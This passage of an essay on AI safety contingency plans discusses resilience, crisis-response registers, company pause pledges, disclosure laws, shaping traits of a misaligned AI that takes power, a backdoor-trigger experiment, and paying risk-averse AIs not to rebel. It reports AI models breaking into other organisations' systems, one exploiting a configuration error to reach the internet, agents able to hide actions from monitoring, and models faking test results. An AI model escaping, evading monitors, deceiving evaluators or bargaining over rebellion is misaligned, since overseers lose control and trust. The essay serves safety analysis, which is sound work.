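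Resilience might also make governments more willing to let companies build dangerous systems. Gruetzemacher recommends it partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development, but that ease is also a reason to worry, since a government could pay for generators instead of restricting AI. Another paper from RAND presents resilience as a source of national advantage and describes a durable competitive strategy as "less about how models are developed" than about how people deploy them. A government that accepted this might feel freer to race. One sign of the problem would be officials citing resilience to oppose limits on AI.

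On the other side, generators and food stores would also help in a hurricane, so they are worth something even if AI never fails. And Gruetzemacher thinks that credible containment plans could deter an AI system from trying to take over by making it less sure of success, a benefit that stocking antidotes against a virus does not have.

### Does response complement prevention?

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies depend too heavily on prevention. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably fail somewhere in a large, complicated system. Developers, cloud companies, power companies and regulators would then have to act together without knowing one another's plans. None of them has much reason to pay for better coordination, because the others would share the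 benefit without paying. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best investment against existential risk, but claims that additional effort may do more good elsewhere.

He proposes a public register of possible crises. Each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts, which are much better found before an emergency than during one. For example, a cloud company might plan to cut off the servers that a developer was relying on to find out what its system had done.

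A simple example supports Mengesha's point about the next bit of effort. If there is a 1% chance each year of an AI accident that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. For $10 million, a government could cut the chance to 0.9%, which would save ten expected lives a year. If the same money could instead fund a joint response that would save 2,000 of the 10,000, it would save 20 expected lives a year, so the response would be the better use of the money. But the response would be useless against an accident that killed everyone, so he is right to make an exception for existential risk.

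It is less clear that response and prevention are complements in the economist's sense, where more of one makes the other more valuable. A joint response would leave fewer lives for prevention to save, just as the antidotes left fewer for the laboratory's seals to save. The two become complements if work on response also improves prevention. A drill might expose a gap in a developer's monitoring, or a company might learn from another's near miss that it has the same fault. Mengesha relies heavily on this sort of learning, so his register would need to change how organisations behave as well as collect their plans.

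He recognises that it might not, because organisations might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and everyone might feel safer because the plans exist. His suggested rewards for good plans could make this worse. They include lighter regulation and access to public computing power, which would make it easier for a developer with a good plan for containing dangerous AI to build such AI. He also suggests that organisations put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. This seems a better incentive because it doesn't reward anyone for planning well and then taking more risk.

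### Promises to stop

A developer can also promise to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards, and to stay paused until it has them. This is prevention, but like any contingency plan it works only if somebody carries it out, and the company will probably be under heavy pressure to continue when the time comes.

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

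A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may soon have the most powerful system. But in a close race, perhaps no company would meet the new condition. If three companies are within two months of each other and each would pause only with a six-month lead, none would pause, even if all three believed their next models were unsafe. Mengesha discusses a similar condition in a 2025 Anthropic proposal, under which a developer could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without them. He likes that the condition is public, but points out that it relaxes a commitment and does nothing to reduce the harm.

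Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work a few months later anyway. In July 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

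In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed more flaws to fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

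These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop even when it is to their disadvantage. But they came after AI systems had already escaped, and each company decided how much to stop and when to start again. In a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

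On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The decision did not follow an incident and was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

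This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after a break-in, but Anthropic still decides when to stop. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei believes AI can be built safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't easily check what a company believes, and a company that earns money by continuing has a motive not to change its mind. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so stopping would now disappoint more people. A promise to stop if a particular test gave a particular result would be easier to check, provided the company couldn't change the test after seeing the result.

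A company's promise to stop can also encourage risk-taking. Regulators and employees might accept dangerous work today because they expect the company to stop in time. If the company would probably revise its promise under pressure, they are relying on a partly symbolic plan, and the public would bear most of the loss if the plan failed.

### What the law requires

In the same essay Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, at least those in the same country, which would weaken the case for Anthropic dropping its pledge. As with the rule that a reactor may not operate without a workable emergency plan, someone outside the company could decide whether it had met the condition.

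The American state laws that Zhang and colleagues describe mainly require disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

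California law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to pause would be harder to ignore if it were part of a framework. But developers write the frameworks themselves, so a company that doesn't want to be bound by such a promise can leave it out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but if developers of models that pose systemic risks don't sign it, they must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Signatories define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest level, which gives authorities time to prepare. Signatories also have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

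Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have less reason to hide one. Prompt reports can help a government warn other developers and treat the injured. But a system that does its damage in an hour will finish long before any of these deadlines, so developers also need something like Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit-breakers.

### If misaligned AI takes power

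In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considers what could still help if people failed to stay in charge. His backup plans are for a world in which researchers can't align AI well enough and companies and governments still give misaligned systems power. It might be impossible for anyone to prevent the first failure, but the second would be a choice made by many people together.

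Some misaligned systems would probably treat people much worse than others would. A system without spite, for example, would not want to frustrate people as an end in itself. A system that valued each additional resource less than the last might be more willing to bargain while humans still had some chance of winning a conflict. A system that cared even slightly about people might leave them the solar system, a negligible part of everything it could eventually reach. Finnveden also has more speculative ideas, such as influencing how AI systems make decisions so that they cooperate with distant civilisations.

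These plans could reduce the loss even if humans could no longer do anything, because the AI itself would carry them out by behaving less badly. This advantage is unusual, since antidotes, for example, are useless after a disaster that leaves nobody to hand them out.

Shaping a misaligned AI's traits is difficult. Finnveden suggests studying how training data, prompts and training methods affect traits such as spite. But developers can test a system only while they still control it, and it may behave differently once they lose control. As a last resort, they could train several models, test them and deploy the one that does best. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort", because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the results. He thinks all his schemes for shaping misaligned AI would be significantly worse than successfully aligning it.

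### Why not simply align it?

In *Plan B*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, Stastny (2025) raises the objection that if developers could remove an AI system's spite, they could perhaps also give it the right goals. Stastny then gives several reasons why partial success might be easier.

Suppose a system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Good behaviour would serve almost any long-term goal, so training does little to favour one over another. A system that wants only to make paperclips could score as well as one that also wants to make people miserable. Developers might therefore be able to remove the desire to cause misery even if they couldn't remove the desire to make paperclips.

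Stastny also expects a system to use some of the same internal machinery for good and bad behaviour, so training on the good behaviour could change the bad. Some goals are also compatible. If one person wants paperclips and another wants red things, red paperclips satisfy both. Lying about preferences takes effort and risks discovery, so a system might hide only some of its goals, leaving the others open to change. He offered these points as intuitions and presented experiments from a then-forthcoming paper.

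His team built a hidden fault into three open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models refused dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, unless the request contained a secret trigger, in which case they gave harmful advice. The team then put the models through safety training that never used the trigger. Training them only to refuse hardly changed how they responded to the trigger. Other copies learned to rank refusing best, a useless answer second and a useful answer worst. With the trigger, these copies gave far fewer highly harmful answers, mainly because their advice became less useful rather than because they refused more often.

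The copies did about as well as before on standard tests of harmless tasks. They also became somewhat more willing to answer dangerous requests, though their answers were rarely useful. Stastny wanted companies to test the method thoroughly before using it.

One comparison shows that such results are easy to misread. The team also tried teaching models that refusing in German was better than giving harmful advice, and this weakened the fault too. Stastny thinks this happened because a stock refusal in German was so unexpected that learning it disrupted the response to the trigger. When the team used more natural refusals, the effect shrank and the original method did better.

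*Training with Honeypots*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a similar result. The researchers wrote answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical value, and used them in safety training. They found that this could make models fail less often under attack and make their failures less harmful.

A member of Stastny's audience suggested that his method was just alignment, since a model that never gives useful advice about bombs is doing what its developers want. Stastny was sympathetic to this view. Whether the method is called alignment hardly matters for bombs, but making bomb advice useless is very different from making a system less spiteful after it takes power. A fault that researchers planted may also be easier to change than a goal that a system developed on its own. Stastny said spite was worth testing next, but he had no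 plans to test it himself.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would then pay the system for its work, so that even a misaligned one would have something to lose by rebelling.

A system that maximised its expected resources would be far too expensive to pay off. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training systems to approximate the utility function

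*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and *α* measures how risk-averse it is. However rich it becomes, its utility never exceeds 1.

Let *p* be the chance, by the system's own estimate, that a rebellion would succeed, and *q* the chance that people would pay it as promised. Suppose that it gets nothing if the rebellion fails or people break their promise. Rebelling is then worth at most *p*, and cooperating for a payment of *x* is worth *q*(1 − *e*^(−*αx*)). The two are equal when

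*x* = −(1/*α*) ln(1 − *p*/*q*),

so any larger payment is enough. With *α* = 0.01, the sums are small:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 89% | 90% | $450 |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough |

Each of these amounts is the present value of a stream of future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, even $393 is only about 10 cents a day. A system with an *α* 10,000 times smaller would require about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a company might still find worthwhile. But a system that was too risk-averse might steal a small sum it was sure of getting instead of working for a larger one.

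Nobody knows whether the training would succeed. Developers would have to teach caution mostly with small or imaginary sums, and a system that is cautious with $40 might not be cautious when the universe is at stake. Thornley and MacAskill are more optimistic, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. They accept that payment would not restrain a system that was almost certain of winning, but they hope it could lead weaker systems to reveal their own misalignment or help align later systems.

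If that help didn't work, the payments might only have postponed the first rebellion until AI was powerful enough to win, as in the example of the doomed climber. Payment could also encourage the risk more directly. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk-averse systems could be useful even if they were misaligned, since people could pay them to do good work. A developer might then treat misalignment as a problem that wages could solve instead of a reason to stop. If it deployed a system it would otherwise have shut down, the public would depend on those wages to keep the system loyal.

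### The same plan from different planners

Suppose someone finds a way to train an AI system so that it would be less spiteful if it took power. A developer, a government and an outside researcher could all support using this method, and it would protect people equally well whoever proposed it.

A developer is in the best position to use the method because it trains the system, but it also has the most to justify. If its directors are preparing for a world in which companies fail to hold back, they are partly predicting their own decision. They can fairly reply that their rivals might continue without them, but there are only a few leading developers, so each has much more influence over the outcome than a household has over the climate. The directors should use the method if they build the system, but they shouldn't treat having the method as a reason to build it.

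A government can require every developer in its territory to use the method, and can also forbid them to build the system. If it lets them build it, it shares responsibility for the danger, like a council that licensed the laboratory. A government with no large AI developers is more like the town, because it can only prepare for what others do. A government with emergency powers to shut down networks might also misuse them. Gruetzemacher says a recovery would be inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power.

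An outside researcher has the least to justify. She can't stop the companies, so she is in much the same position as the doctor who stocks antidotes for the town. But a developer might cite her work as a reason to go ahead. She can make this harder by publishing her method's limits alongside it, as Finnveden did when he wrote that his schemes were much worse than alignment. If a company then quoted her results without those limits, she could correct it in public more easily than an employee could.
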